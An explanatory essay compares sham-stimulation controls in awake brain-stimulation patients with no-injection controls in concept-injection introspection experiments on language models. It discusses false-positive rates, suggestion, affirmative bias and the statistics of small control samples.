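# Sham trials, suggestion and expectation in brain stimulation and activation injection experiments

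## Stimulation, injection and the ways a report can arise

Intracranial electrical stimulation delivers a small current directly to brain tissue through electrodes that surgeons have placed on or in the brain. Surgeons have used it for nearly 150 years, mostly to find out which tissue they must spare in an operation. Because the patient is awake, the procedure also offers a rare chance to change a human brain at a known spot and hear the patient describe the result. AI researchers have recently built a similar experiment for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They alter the numbers inside a model while it processes text, then ask it whether it detects anything.

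In both kinds of experiment, the evidence may be a single word, "yes". A subject (a patient, a volunteer or a model) can come to say it in several ways, some of them unrelated to the electrical current or the altered activations. Most of the difficulty in designing such an experiment is working out which one produced the answer.

### A trial with a patient

The best-known practitioner was Wilder Penfield, who founded the Montreal Neurological Institute in 1934 and mapped brain function from the movements and sensations of hundreds of patients. In *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience*, the neuroscientist Kieran Fox recalls a Canadian television clip in which Penfield stimulates a woman's temporal lobe and she smells burnt toast.

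Present-day trials are quicker and more routine. *Fidelity of first-person reports following intracranial neuromodulation of the human brain* (Fox and Parvizi, 2021) describes the procedure at one American hospital, where doctors temporarily place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures. The clinician picks two neighbouring electrodes, sends an alternating current of 2 to 10 milliamps between them for a second or two, and then asks an open question, such as "Did you notice anything?" The patient describes something or reports no change, and the clinician usually moves on to the next trial ten or twenty seconds later. A session lasts 45 to 90 minutes.

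Stimulation often produces no report. In *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026) stimulated 660 sites on the inner surface of the brain's hemispheres in 63 patients, and a little over a third of the sites produced a report. Some patients felt a sensation in one part of the body, while others described floating in space, or foreboding along with a feeling of being strong enough to face whatever was coming. Researchers have to rely heavily on what patients say about feelings like floating because, unlike a twitching hand, nobody else can observe them.

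The basic safeguard is sham stimulation, a trial exactly like a real one except that no current flows. The experimenter adjusts the same settings, presses the same buttons and asks the same question.

### A trial with a language model

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The residual stream is the main channel that carries activations from one layer to the next. It is a running total to which each layer adds its result. Because the total is a list of numbers, a researcher with access to the model can add another list to it.

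The list to add is a concept vector, which stands for some idea. To make one for dust, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded the activations just before its reply, and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "dust". Whatever the prompts have in common cancels out, and the remainder is, roughly, what is peculiar to dust. Concept injection, also called steering, adds this vector to the model's activations while it processes some other text:

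h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and one token, v is the concept vector, and α sets the strength. Researchers scale v differently, so values of α can't be compared directly across studies. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) scales v to the length of the original activation, so α = 0.2 adds a vector one fifth as long. The useful range is narrow. In Gemma-3-27B, an openly available Google model, injections at α = 0.1 usually went undetected, while those at α = 0.4 could break the format of the answer.

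Lindsey's prompt told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and that some trials are controls. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about. When Lindsey injected the dust vector into Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an artificially prominent sense of dust. It reported nothing in a no-injection trial with the same prompt and question but unaltered activations. The model succeeded in only about one trial in five at the best settings Lindsey found. "Thought" is the experimenters' word for the vector, and the procedure doesn't require the vector to be a literal thought.

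The clinician asks the patient an open question about what, if anything, they noticed, whereas the model's prompt mentions the manipulation and invites the model to report it.

### How a "yes" can come about

Experimenters hope that a report arises because the subject detects the intervention, or at least its effect. A report that depends closely on where the current goes is a good sign of this. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (2020), patients looked at a human face during stimulation and reported whether it became distorted. They reported distortion only when current flowed, and only at some of the sites that respond selectively to faces. The researchers called these reports anecdotal because they could not run a tightly controlled procedure at the bedside.

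The same answer can also come from suggestion, meaning anything in the instructions, questions or setting that leads a subject to report an effect whether or not one occurred. Psychologists use a related term, demand characteristics, for cues from which a subject can infer the answer the experimenter hopes for. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* (2012) recounts that Martin Orne, the psychologist who introduced the idea, was struck by how helpful research participants were and how readily they played the "good subject". But suggestion can also work on subjects who have no wish to please. One of Fox and Parvizi's patients reported an urge to urinate after a sham trial. The urge may well have been real but coincidental, with the question leading the patient to report it as an effect of stimulation. The wording of a prompt can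 affect a model's reports in a similar way. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that, under one rewording of their prompt, Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of single objects, such as "temptation" for an apple, although nothing had been injected.

Sham and no-injection trials control for suggestion. The instructions are the same as on real trials, so they will produce just as many "yes" answers when nothing is stimulated or injected, and the experimenter can count those answers. This works only if the two kinds of trial look alike to the subject, and only for influences present on both. The controls miss each of the remaining explanations because one of these conditions fails.

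A cue such as heat can reveal whether a trial is real or sham. *Neuroplastic effects of transcranial near-infrared stimulation (tNIRS) on the motor cortex* (2015) tested infrared light on the brain from outside the skull. All the subjects felt heat under the real light, 7.7% felt it under the sham, and two thirds could tell the two apart. A subject who can tell them apart can expect an effect only on the real trials, so a lack of reported effects on sham trials doesn't rule out suggestion. The remedy is blinding, which means keeping the subject, the examiner or the person who rates the answers from knowing which trials are real.

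The cue that reveals an injection to a model is often its own output. Lindsey describes a reply in which Opus 4.1 first denied any injected thought, then wrote "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and only then reported detecting an injected thought. Anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from reading the reply. A text-only control tests for this by giving the altered text to a model with unaltered activations and asking for the same report. If that model also answers "yes", the text alone was enough to produce the report. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, instead rule out this cue by fixing the text of the first part of the conversation in advance, injecting the vector only while the model processes that part, and removing it before asking the question.

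An injection can also cause affirmative bias, a tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question. No-injection trials cannot expose this bias, because it arises only when something is injected. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured how far an injection raised the score for "YES" relative to "NO" in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. At one setting, the gap shifted by 3.19 points when the question was about an injected thought, and by 3.22 points when it was about something plainly false, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Over all 40 settings, the two shifts were nearly identical. Lindsey ran the same kind of check on Opus 4.1 and found no rise in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so the bias depends on the model and setting, and each experiment has to test for it. Experimenters can do so by asking unrelated questions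 whose correct answer is "no". Alternatively, they can ask something that "yes" does not answer, such as which of ten sentences received the injection.

The subject may also notice only a general disturbance. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in the usual design the model's state is unusual on every injection trial and on no others. A model that detects only that something is unusual will therefore score just as well as one that recognises the injection. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept but they did not alter its activations. Models that had passed the ordinary test often classed these trials as injections too. Models' wrong guesses also suggest that they notice only a general disturbance. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, looked at 4,733 trials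 on which a large Qwen model claimed to detect a thought but named the wrong concept. The guess was "apple" in three quarters of them.

To address this objection, the experimenter needs a different kind of disturbance for comparison. This can be a prompt like Singh and colleagues', or an impact-matched random perturbation, which is a random vector scaled to disrupt the model's output as much as the concept vector does. A similar problem arises with patients, because stimulation can set off abnormal electrical activity or a seizure, and a patient may report that instead of the effect of the current at the chosen site. Lyu and colleagues discard any report that coincides with one. The objection doesn't affect the weaker claim that a model registers when something is off, but anyone who claims that the model recognises a change to its own activations has to answer it.

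### Counting the answers

Each trial is either real or sham, and each answer is "yes" or "no", which gives four outcomes.

| | Subject says "yes" | Subject says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Real trial (current or injection) | Hit | Miss |
| Sham or no-injection trial | False positive | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real trials on which the subject reports an effect. The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of sham or no-injection trials on which the subject reports one. Each rate is calculated from one row of the table, and a study without sham trials has data for only the top row.

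A hit rate shows whether stimulation had an effect only when it is compared with the rate of "yes" answers on sham trials. Suppose a patient receives 20 real stimulations and reports an effect on 8 of them, a hit rate of 40%. If the patient also says "yes" on 8 of 20 sham trials, the current made no difference to the answers. If the patient says "yes" on only 1 of 20 sham trials, the false-positive rate is 5%, and most of the 8 reports depended on the current. Even a high hit rate is not enough by itself, because a patient who says "yes" on every trial scores 100%.

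Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested Gemma-3-27B in its base form, before the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of injection trials and on 42.3% of trials with no injection. The finished assistant, at one of the same injection strengths, had a hit rate of only 10.8% but no false positives. Only the assistant's reports are evidence of detection, even though it had about a quarter as many hits. Awake brain stimulation patients also have a low false-positive rate, about 7% in Fox and Parvizi's records.

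Both rates also depend on how readily a subject says "yes". The response criterion is the amount of evidence a subject requires before saying "yes", and instructions can shift it without making the subject better at telling real trials from sham ones. Sensitivity, written d′, combines the two rates to measure only that ability.

### Altered reports and altered experience

An expectation effect is a change in what someone feels, does or reports that comes from believing an intervention is happening. These three can change separately. On a sham trial, a patient who feels nothing may say "yes" to be agreeable, in which case only the report has changed. Another may expect a tingle and really feel one. Both answers count as false positives because there was no current, even though the second patient correctly reported a sensation.

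The distinction has caused a long argument over the rubber hand illusion, in which people watch someone stroke a rubber hand while their own hidden hand receives the same strokes, and come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* (2020) links reports of the illusion to a person's general responsiveness to imaginative suggestion, and proposes that demand characteristics may generate the experience itself. The evidence is correlational and other researchers dispute it. In *Reply to: No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion* (2022), the proposal's defenders concede that they could not compare groups with different expectations, as they had hoped, because their instructions failed to change what people expected.

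Believing that the current is on may also affect behaviour. *Effects of online and offline trigeminal nerve stimulation on visuomotor learning* (2024) reports two experiments, each with a sham group of 21 people. In one group 5 people, and in the other 8, reported feeling a current that was never on. Early in the second experiment, those who reported feeling it learned a movement task about as fast as people who received real stimulation, while the rest of the sham group learned more slowly. These subgroups are tiny, and the researchers defined them after the fact. Perhaps people who were doing well concluded that the device must be on. Civile (2026), in *Anodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (TDCS) at Fp3–Fp2*, tested whether expectation affects performance on a face recognition task by adding a third group that did the task with no stimulation procedure. If taking part in a stimulation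 study changes performance, the sham group should differ from this one. Civile concludes that expectation does not explain the effect of the current on that task.

If the blinding holds, comparing real with sham trials removes both kinds of expectation effect, so an experimenter who only wants to know whether the current had an effect doesn't need to separate them. Separating them requires a measure other than the verbal answer. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025) had people reproduce what they had perceived. Changing how often each stimulus appeared, or the reward for each answer, did not change the reproductions, which suggests that it did not change what people saw either. The paper acknowledges that no such measure is certain to capture only experience.

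Researchers can inspect a model's activations directly. When Lindsey told models to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing out a sentence, their activations shifted towards the vector for that word. A prompt can therefore change a model's internal state as well as its answer. This is the nearest counterpart to a person's expectation changing more than their report, though a shift in activations is not evidence of a feeling.

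Successful detection does not show that a system feels anything, either. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of the activations passes a threshold. Such a rule could have an excellent hit rate and almost no false positives, yet few people would suppose that it felt anything. Nobody doubts that patients have feelings, but the reasons for believing this do not come from sham trials. Lindsey says that his experiments do not address whether AI systems have subjective experience, and the methods for judging a "yes" can be used without answering that question.

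## Running sham stimulation in awake neurosurgical patients

Sham trials with neurosurgical patients have to fit into a clinical procedure, and time at the bedside is short. Experimenters can usually run only a few sham trials among many real ones.

### A mapping session, step by step

At Stanford, where Fox and Parvizi collected their records, the examiner stimulates the implanted electrodes one pair at a time. Each stimulation is a train of square pulses, each lasting 200 to 300 microseconds, delivered at 50 per second. Lyu and colleagues, at the same hospital, keep the current below the level that sets off after-discharges, bursts of abnormal activity that outlast the stimulation. Other teams find that level by starting with a low current and raising it. Tamada, Enatsu and colleagues (2019), in *Psychogenic Pseudo-responses in an Electrical Cortical Stimulation*, describe using steps of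 1 or 2 milliamps while watching both the patient and the brain recording.

The standard question is "Did you notice anything?" or "Any change?", with no mention of a sensation or body part. The examiner asks more specific questions later, if the patient has described something that needs clarifying.

The timing of the next stimulation also depends on the patient's answer. When a patient reports no change, the next stimulation typically follows within a few seconds, at a higher current. When a patient describes something complex, the examiner may spend one or two minutes asking about it. The current therefore tends to rise along with the number of times the patient has been questioned. A patient who reports something only at the highest setting may be responding to the current, or may have decided by the fourth time they were asked that there must be something to notice. Replacing one of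 the steps with a sham helps distinguish these explanations.

Some equipment makes it easier to imitate a real trial during a sham. On the system that Tamada and colleagues use, the examiner ticks a "sham stimulation" box in the control software and then operates everything as usual, but no current reaches the electrodes. The patient would have a reason to answer differently if the examiner paused longer before a sham, skipped adjusting the settings, or spoke in a different voice. No software can prevent the change in voice. Blinding the examiner requires separate methods.

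Lyu and colleagues log the settings of every trial digitally, film the session, and have people transcribe the patient's words from the video and check them against the bedside notes. If a patient says "yes" on a sham trial, a researcher can then look up what happened just before it.

### What patients reported on 159 sham trials

Doctors had long used sham trials without measuring how often patients reported an effect during them. Fox and Parvizi were worried by an earlier study, by other researchers, of transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak current through the scalp. People in that study who received only the sham had reported fatigue, pain, anxiety and changes in mood, much the same complaints that such treatments are supposed to relieve. If patients with electrodes inside the brain were equally unsure of what the current was doing to them, much of the published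 work on stimulation and experience would be in doubt.

A review of more than a decade of mapping sessions found 159 sham trials in 44 patients. The patients correctly reported nothing on 148 of them. The other 11 were false positives, a rate of 6.9%. This rate is approximate because there were so few false positives. Its 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 12%, using the Wilson method and treating the trials as independent.

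The 11 false reports came from 11 different patients, a quarter of the group. Unlike the 6.9% rate per sham, this share depends heavily on how many shams each patient had. If every sham carried the same 6.9% risk, a patient would have a 25% chance of giving at least one false report in four shams, and about a 50% chance in ten. So the 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of patients are suggestible and the rest are immune. More of them would probably have given a false report if the clinicians had run twice as many shams.

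Fox and Parvizi stress that no patient gave more than one false report, even after numerous shams. This is somewhat reassuring, but it could easily be luck. The patients had 3.6 shams each on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so some had far more than others. With those figures, if the 11 false reports had fallen at random among the 159 trials, about two pairs would be expected to come from the same patient, so finding none is only slightly unusual.

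None of the false reports was elaborate or looked like an invented story, and no patient moved in response to a sham. Many of the reports resembled the effect of the real stimulation just before. Two patients smelled something when the examiner stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain above the eyes, and reported a similar smell on a sham trial a moment later. Another false report came right after a stimulation that had set off a mild seizure, with the odd sensations that often precede one. These patients may have been describing something they still felt.

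A less strict count could leave out those three reports and one patient's urge to urinate, which would lower the rate to 7 in 159, or 4.4%. Leaving out a lingering smell makes sense when measuring how often patients make things up, because it is no evidence that they do. But the strict count is the right one for mapping what a particular spot in the brain does. On a real trial the examiner would have attributed the lingering smell to the wrong electrodes, which makes it just as misleading as an invented one.

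The overall figure of 6.9% combines lingering effects and suggestion, and measuring them separately would be useful. A sham right after a strong effect mostly tests for lingering, whereas one after several uneventful trials mostly tests for suggestion. An experimenter who plans the shams in advance can include both kinds and report a rate for each.

Fox and Parvizi also checked whether the patients who gave false reports were confused, since severe epilepsy often impairs thinking and memory. In the 32 patients with IQ scores on file, they found no significant relationship between IQ and the false-positive rate (r = 0.18, p = 0.33). Patients with higher scores tended to give slightly more false reports, the opposite of what we would expect if confusion caused them. With only 32 patients, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, and three or four trials give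 only a crude estimate of each patient's false-positive rate. A strong effect of low IQ is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is still possible.

They conclude that patients' reports of whether stimulation is changing their experience are highly reliable, and they find this remarkable in people who had just had brain surgery and were nearly all taking painkillers. The conclusion seems fair for the group as a whole, but answering "no" to three or four shams can't establish that a given patient is reliable. Someone who would say "yes" to half of all shams still has a one in sixteen chance of getting four in a row right, and someone who would say "yes" to a fifth of them has a chance of about 40%.

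The trials are also limited because they all took place at one hospital during ordinary clinical sessions, and nobody scheduled them to estimate a rate. The figure is too high for patients in general if clinicians gave extra shams to patients they had doubts about, and too low if they skipped shams when a patient was tired or difficult. The examiner, who had to withhold the current while pressing the buttons, presumably knew which trials were shams. Any hint of this in the examiner's manner would have made "no" the easier answer, which would tend to make patients look more reliable than they are.

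Lyu and colleagues give a newer and apparently much lower figure from the same hospital, but it is hard to use. They describe reports under sham as very rare, "3 of 1837 trials", and call this consistent with the earlier finding, without making clear whether all 1,837 trials were shams. If they were, the rate is 0.16%, about forty times lower than before, which is hard to call consistent. If the total includes real stimulations, three false reports at the old rate would correspond to only about 43 shams. Until this is clarified, the older figure is safer for planning an experiment.

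### Two patients who responded to shams

Tamada and colleagues, neurosurgeons in Sapporo, Japan, had a very different experience with two patients. They call these patients' responses psychogenic, meaning caused by the patients' minds rather than the current.

The first was a 43-year-old man with an IQ of 75 who could not see the left half of his visual field. On the first day of mapping, his reports didn't fit what is known about the brain. For example, he reported visual symptoms when the team stimulated part of the frontal lobe, and the area that seemed to produce visual effects was surprisingly large for someone missing so much of his sight. On the second day, the team mixed sham trials with real ones. He reported a white light in the centre of his vision during both real and sham stimulation of the right precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the brain towards the back. Stimulation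 there had produced nothing the day before, although the team had used a different arrangement of electrodes then.

The second patient was 17, with an IQ of 89. He was nervous and complained of vague symptoms before the stimulation began, so the team included sham trials in his session.

| Patient and site | Report with real current | Report under sham |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 43, right precuneus | White light | White light |
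| Aged 17, right anterior insula | Numb buttocks | Numb buttocks |
| Aged 17, right parietal white matter | Impaired hearing | Heat in both hands |
| Aged 17, left posterior cingulate gyrus | Nothing | Numbness in both feet |
| Aged 17, left supramarginal gyrus | Nothing | White light |

At two of these sites, the younger patient reported an effect only when there was no current. At the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, he gave the same report with and without current. The current may well have had a real effect there, but we can't tell from his reports.

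Nothing in the reports themselves showed that they were false. The older man's white light appeared at about the same time under real and sham stimulation, and in both cases he mentioned it when the examiner asked. Without the sham trials, the team's only reason for suspicion would have been the implausible map from the first day. A surgeon who believes a wrong map may spare tissue that causes seizures or remove tissue that the patient needs. In this case the surgeons disconnected a region that included part of the area with false responses. The man had no new deficits, and his seizures had not returned two years later.

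Tamada and colleagues suspect that cognitive impairment played a part in the first patient, and youth and a nervous disposition in the second. They also suspect leading questions, long sessions and clear cues to when the stimulation starts. They mention personality disorders as a possible risk, because other researchers have linked these to seizures of psychological origin. These are informed guesses based on two patients with no comparison group, and the Stanford data on IQ don't support cognitive impairment as a cause. The advice on procedure is still worth following, because it takes little effort and each of the procedural features gives a patient either a hint about when to report something or more opportunities to do so.

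Their rule is to mix sham trials in with real ones as soon as a patient reports something atypical or inexplicable, and to run at least two shams to see whether the false response happens again.

### How both findings can be true

Fox and Parvizi averaged over every patient for whom they could find a sham trial. Tamada and colleagues described two patients because their responses were strange, and did not say how many others they had mapped without trouble. Their cases therefore show that repeated false responses occur, but not how often. They knew of no earlier reports of such responses, which may mean that the responses are rare or that few people had looked for them.

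The Stanford records also don't rule out patients who repeatedly give false reports during sham trials. Even if the sham trials had been certain to detect such patients, finding none among 44 would be compatible with a true share of up to about one in fifteen. Detection was far from certain, since a patient who had only one sham trial could not have given two false reports.

A low average can also include a few very unreliable people. Suppose one patient in twenty says "yes" to half of their shams. If everyone had the same number of shams, those patients would add only 2.5 percentage points to the overall rate, which could still be 7% once lingering sensations and ordinary mistakes were included. Most patients' reports would then be more trustworthy than the average suggests, while reports from the one in twenty would be close to worthless.

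This is a reason to give every patient some shams, in addition to the extra ones that Tamada and colleagues recommend when something looks odd. Their rule works only when the false report is implausible. An examiner who stimulates the visual cortex expects the patient to report a flash of light, so a false report of one would arouse no suspicion, and only a sham that was already planned would expose it.

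### When a patient responds to a sham

A single false report does not justify discarding a patient's data. Excluding every patient who made one would have removed a quarter of the patients at Stanford, several of whom were probably describing a sensation left over from the previous trial. The examiner should first check whether the false report resembles the effect of the previous trial. If it does, the examiner can wait until the patient says the sensation has gone and then run another sham. If the second sham produces nothing, the trials were probably too close together, and longer gaps after strong effects should help.

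If the report doesn't resemble anything that came before, the patient needs more shams. Tamada and colleagues set a minimum of two, which is reasonable because a patient with the average Stanford rate would give false reports on both shams less than once in 200 times. A patient who does so is probably not average. This assumes that the two trials are independent. Two shams in quick succession after a strong real effect are not, so it is better to put some uneventful trials between them.

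How to treat a patient's reports from real trials depends on how widely the patient also reports effects under sham. If this seems confined to one site, the criteria that Lyu and colleagues apply are a reasonable guide. They exclude an effect that the patient also reports under sham. They also require that the effect return when they stimulate the same site again, and that it grow stronger with more current and weaker with less. These further tests are useful because a site may have had only one or two shams, too few to rule out suggestion there. But suggestion can affect these tests too. A patient who remembers what happened last time can repeat the answer, and one who can tell that the examiner is turning up the current can describe a stronger effect. Varying the current in an unpredictable order, with shams in between, makes both harder.

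When a patient gives false reports at several sites, as the 17-year-old did, removing individual sites is not enough, because the problem is with the patient's answers in general. Tamada and colleagues found it difficult to complete the mapping of their older patient, and they describe such responses as a critical limitation of the method. The examiner can stop and try again on another day with a shorter session and less conspicuous cues. Otherwise, the examiner has to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on the patient's description, such as a twitching hand or an interruption of speech. Even this evidence should be treated with some care, since the older man's implausible results included motor symptoms in an arm and a leg.

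Researchers do best to set these rules before the session and report how many patients and sites the rules excluded, because dropping unreliable patients after seeing the results can produce a very low false-positive rate among those who remain.

### Follow-up questions and the content of a report

Sham trials test whether stimulation had an effect much better than they test how the patient describes it. This difference matters most for the memories that Penfield's patients seemed to relive, the most famous results in the field.

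*Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022) re-examines what was presumably the first such case. In 1934 Penfield stimulated the upper part of the temporal lobe in a 14-year-old girl, and she cried out that she heard many people shouting. Penfield wrote that "on inquiry" she said she could hear her mother and brothers. He came to believe that such stimulation replayed a stored record of the patient's past. Sjöberg considers another explanation, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed in the 1960s. The site lies next to the part of the brain that handles hearing, so the current may have produced a vague impression of noise. As the girl tried to make sense of it, the conversation with her surgeon may have helped turn the noise into voices and the voices into her family.

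If that is what happened, a sham trial would not have revealed it. Without current, she would have had no noise to interpret and would correctly have said that she noticed nothing. A patient can answer every sham trial correctly and still give descriptions of real stimulation that depend heavily on the examiner's questions.

Some of the evidence fits this account. Surgeons routinely stimulate the cortex when they remove brain tumours from awake patients, but according to a review that Sjöberg cites, nobody has published a case of a relived memory from such an operation in the past half century. One of the nine explanations in that review is that surgeons who find these experiences interesting ask about them more. The highest rate came from a trial of deep brain stimulation for Alzheimer's disease, in which 20 of 42 patients had flashbacks. Patients in a trial about memory may well expect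 to have memories, but these patients also had impaired memory, which could explain the result without any suggestion from the researchers.

In the same trial, one patient recalled at 7 volts that he had been helping someone find something on his property, and at 10 volts that it had been at night around Halloween. The added detail looks like an effect that grows with the dose, but the patient might also have filled it in because he was going over the same scene a second time.

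The current itself may make false memories more likely. Sjöberg describes a 1982 experiment by Fried and colleagues in which awake patients saw faces or lines and later had to pick them out from several choices. Stimulating the upper temporal lobe while they chose made them more likely to "remember" items they had never seen. The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could count the errors. Childhood memories usually can't be checked this way, and Sjöberg accepts that we can't tell from the published cases whether Penfield's patients were remembering or constructing.

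An examiner can limit the influence of the questions and keep a record of them. Baldwin's 1952 thesis, *Functional Representation in the Temporal Lobe of Man*, draws on Penfield's records of 157 temporal lobe operations. It reports that Penfield's team carefully controlled the conditions of stimulation and questioning and wrote down the patients' answers word for word, in order. Baldwin was working under Penfield's guidance and is hardly a neutral witness, but the practice is a good one because such a record shows what a patient said first and which earlier stimulation might still have been having an effect.

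The record of each trial needs to include the examiner's words as well as the patient's. The published account of the 14-year-old gives her answer about her mother and brothers but not the question. Her answer would be much stronger evidence if the question was "What did you hear?" than if it was "Did you know any of the people?" Prompting has the least effect on the patient's reply to the first open question, so it makes sense to score that reply separately from the rest of the conversation.

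## Running no-injection trials in language models

No-injection trials are much easier to run than bedside sham trials. Each takes a few seconds of computing, the model doesn't get tired, and the text it receives can match that of an injection trial exactly, so no pause or change of voice gives the condition away. Researchers could run thousands, but several well-known results rest on 100 or fewer, and finding no false positives in so few trials doesn't rule out a low false-positive rate.

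### Lindsey's protocol

Many later experiments copy or adapt Lindsey's procedure, in which each trial is a short scripted conversation. In the first message, the sender claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and wants to assess how well it detects them. The sender also says that half the trials will contain a thought about a specific word and the other half will be controls. The script gives the model's reply as "Ok." The sender's next message begins "Ok, let's get started." Then, under the label "Trial 1", the sender asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

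The vectors represent 50 words, including "trumpets", "secrecy" and "milk". Lindsey computed each one by taking the activations for the word and subtracting the average activations for 100 other words. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations from the line break just before "Trial 1" until the model finished answering. The injection therefore altered the activations throughout the question and answer, but not during the explanation of the experiment.

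He tried four strengths at layers spread evenly through each model, with 50 trials for each combination. Opus 4.1 did best at a layer about two thirds of the way through, with a strength of 2, though 4 worked about as well.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer has to be coherent, claim to notice a thought, and name the right word or something close to it. The claim also has to come before the word or together with it. An answer that starts with the word fails, because the vector may simply have made the model produce it. By these rules, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at its best setting.

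That figure may be slightly too high. Ten successes in 50 trials would be compatible with a true rate from 11% to 33%, and the setting that scores best out of many tends to owe part of its score to luck. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, who study models that process pictures as well as text, guarded against this by choosing the layer and strength with 50 concepts and then testing 100 others. Gemma-3-27B's success rate was 38% on the first set and 33% on the second.

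The 20% also leaves out trials on which the model reported a thought but named the wrong word, so it is not an ordinary hit rate. On a no-injection trial there is no right word, so any claim to detect a thought counts as a false positive. Lindsey scores each model by subtracting its false-positive rate from its success rate. This is a demanding test for Opus 4.1, but it can be unfair to other models. Suppose a model claims a thought on 50% of injection trials and 10% of no-injection trials, but names the right word on only 5% of injection trials. Its score would be −5 points, even though it clearly distinguishes the two kinds of trial.

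It is better to compare injection and no-injection trials in two ways. The first counts every "yes" the same way on both kinds of trial. The second tests naming by randomly assigning a word to each no-injection trial and counting how often the model happens to produce it.

### What 0 in 100 allows

Lindsey reports no false positives in 100 trials for the production models, the versions of Claude that Anthropic releases. He tested nine models in 2025, the newest of which was Opus 4.1. He presumably ran 100 trials on each. If he instead split 100 trials among the nine models, each had only about 11, and the evidence for any one model would be much weaker.

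A model can have a real tendency to give false positives and still get through 100 trials without one. If its true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1%, a run of 100 clean trials would happen 37% of the time. With a true rate of 3%, it would still happen almost 5% of the time. By convention, the upper bound is the rate at which the chance falls to exactly 5%:

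p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 trials the bound is 3.0%. Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) makes the same point about its own measurements: no errors in 100 pairs puts the true rate below roughly 3%, with 95% confidence, and does not establish that it is zero. (A two-sided 95% interval is slightly wider and runs up to 3.6%.)

This is good enough for Opus 4.1, because a false-positive rate of 3% could not explain a success rate of 20%, especially when a success requires naming the right word.

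Weaker effects need more no-injection trials to distinguish them from false positives. Lederman and Mahowald also report a false-positive rate of 0%, from 30 no-injection trials on Qwen3-235B and 50 on Llama 3.1 405B, which gives upper bounds of 9.5% and 5.8%. At the best layer, the Qwen model claimed to detect a thought on 53.9% of injection trials, far above the bound. At the worst layer it did so on 3.6%, and 30 no-injection trials can't rule out a false-positive rate that high. The study ran 61,575 injection trials on this model, so 500 more trials without injection would have increased the total by less than 1%.

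The bound also applies only to the prompt that the experimenter used, so more repeats can't rule out false reports under other prompts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues ran their trials on Gemma-3-27B with the number in the label "Trial 1" varied up to 10. Their 0% rate of false reports holds within that range. Some numbers outside it cause false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably leads the model to report a thought about apples. The question also matters. When Lindsey simply asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" 20% of the time with no injection.

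### Accuracy or a habit of denial

A model that always answers "no" never gives a false positive, and neither does one that always refuses to answer, because Lindsey's grading instructions count a reply that doesn't answer the question as a "no". He notes that some older Claude models are reluctant to take part in exercises like this one, so their perfect scores on no-injection trials may reflect only that reluctance.

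Opus 4.1 sometimes answers "yes" and names the right word when a concept is injected, so its zero "yes" answers on no-injection trials are more informative than the same result from a model that always answers "no". The result still depends on how much evidence the model needs before it answers "yes", and training has a large effect on that threshold.

Anthropic's unreleased "helpful-only" variants start from the same pretrained models as the public versions, but are then trained with the aim of minimising refusals and with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some of them had high false-positive rates, as base models generally did. No base model scored above zero after Lindsey subtracted false positives from successes. But three of the helpful-only variants (of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3) had success rates significantly above their false-positive rates, so a model can be prone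 to answering "yes" and still have some ability to detect injections.

Macar and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which the false positives disappear. They used OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers publish a copy from each stage. The base model had a high false-positive rate. The next copy, trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), was no better. Its outputs reported an injected thought more often in trials without an injection than in trials with one. The false-positive rate first fell to about zero after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better answer in each of many pairs.

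They then repeated this step themselves with 5,000 pairs. Ordinary DPO gave a hit rate 14.4 percentage points above the false-positive rate. Training the model to imitate only the better answers put the hit rate 13.5 points below the false-positive rate, and swapping the better and worse answers put it 21.8 points below. The topic of the answers mattered much less. With all the safety examples removed, the hit rate was still 11.5 points above the false-positive rate, so the model doesn't need training in refusing dangerous requests to learn the distinction.

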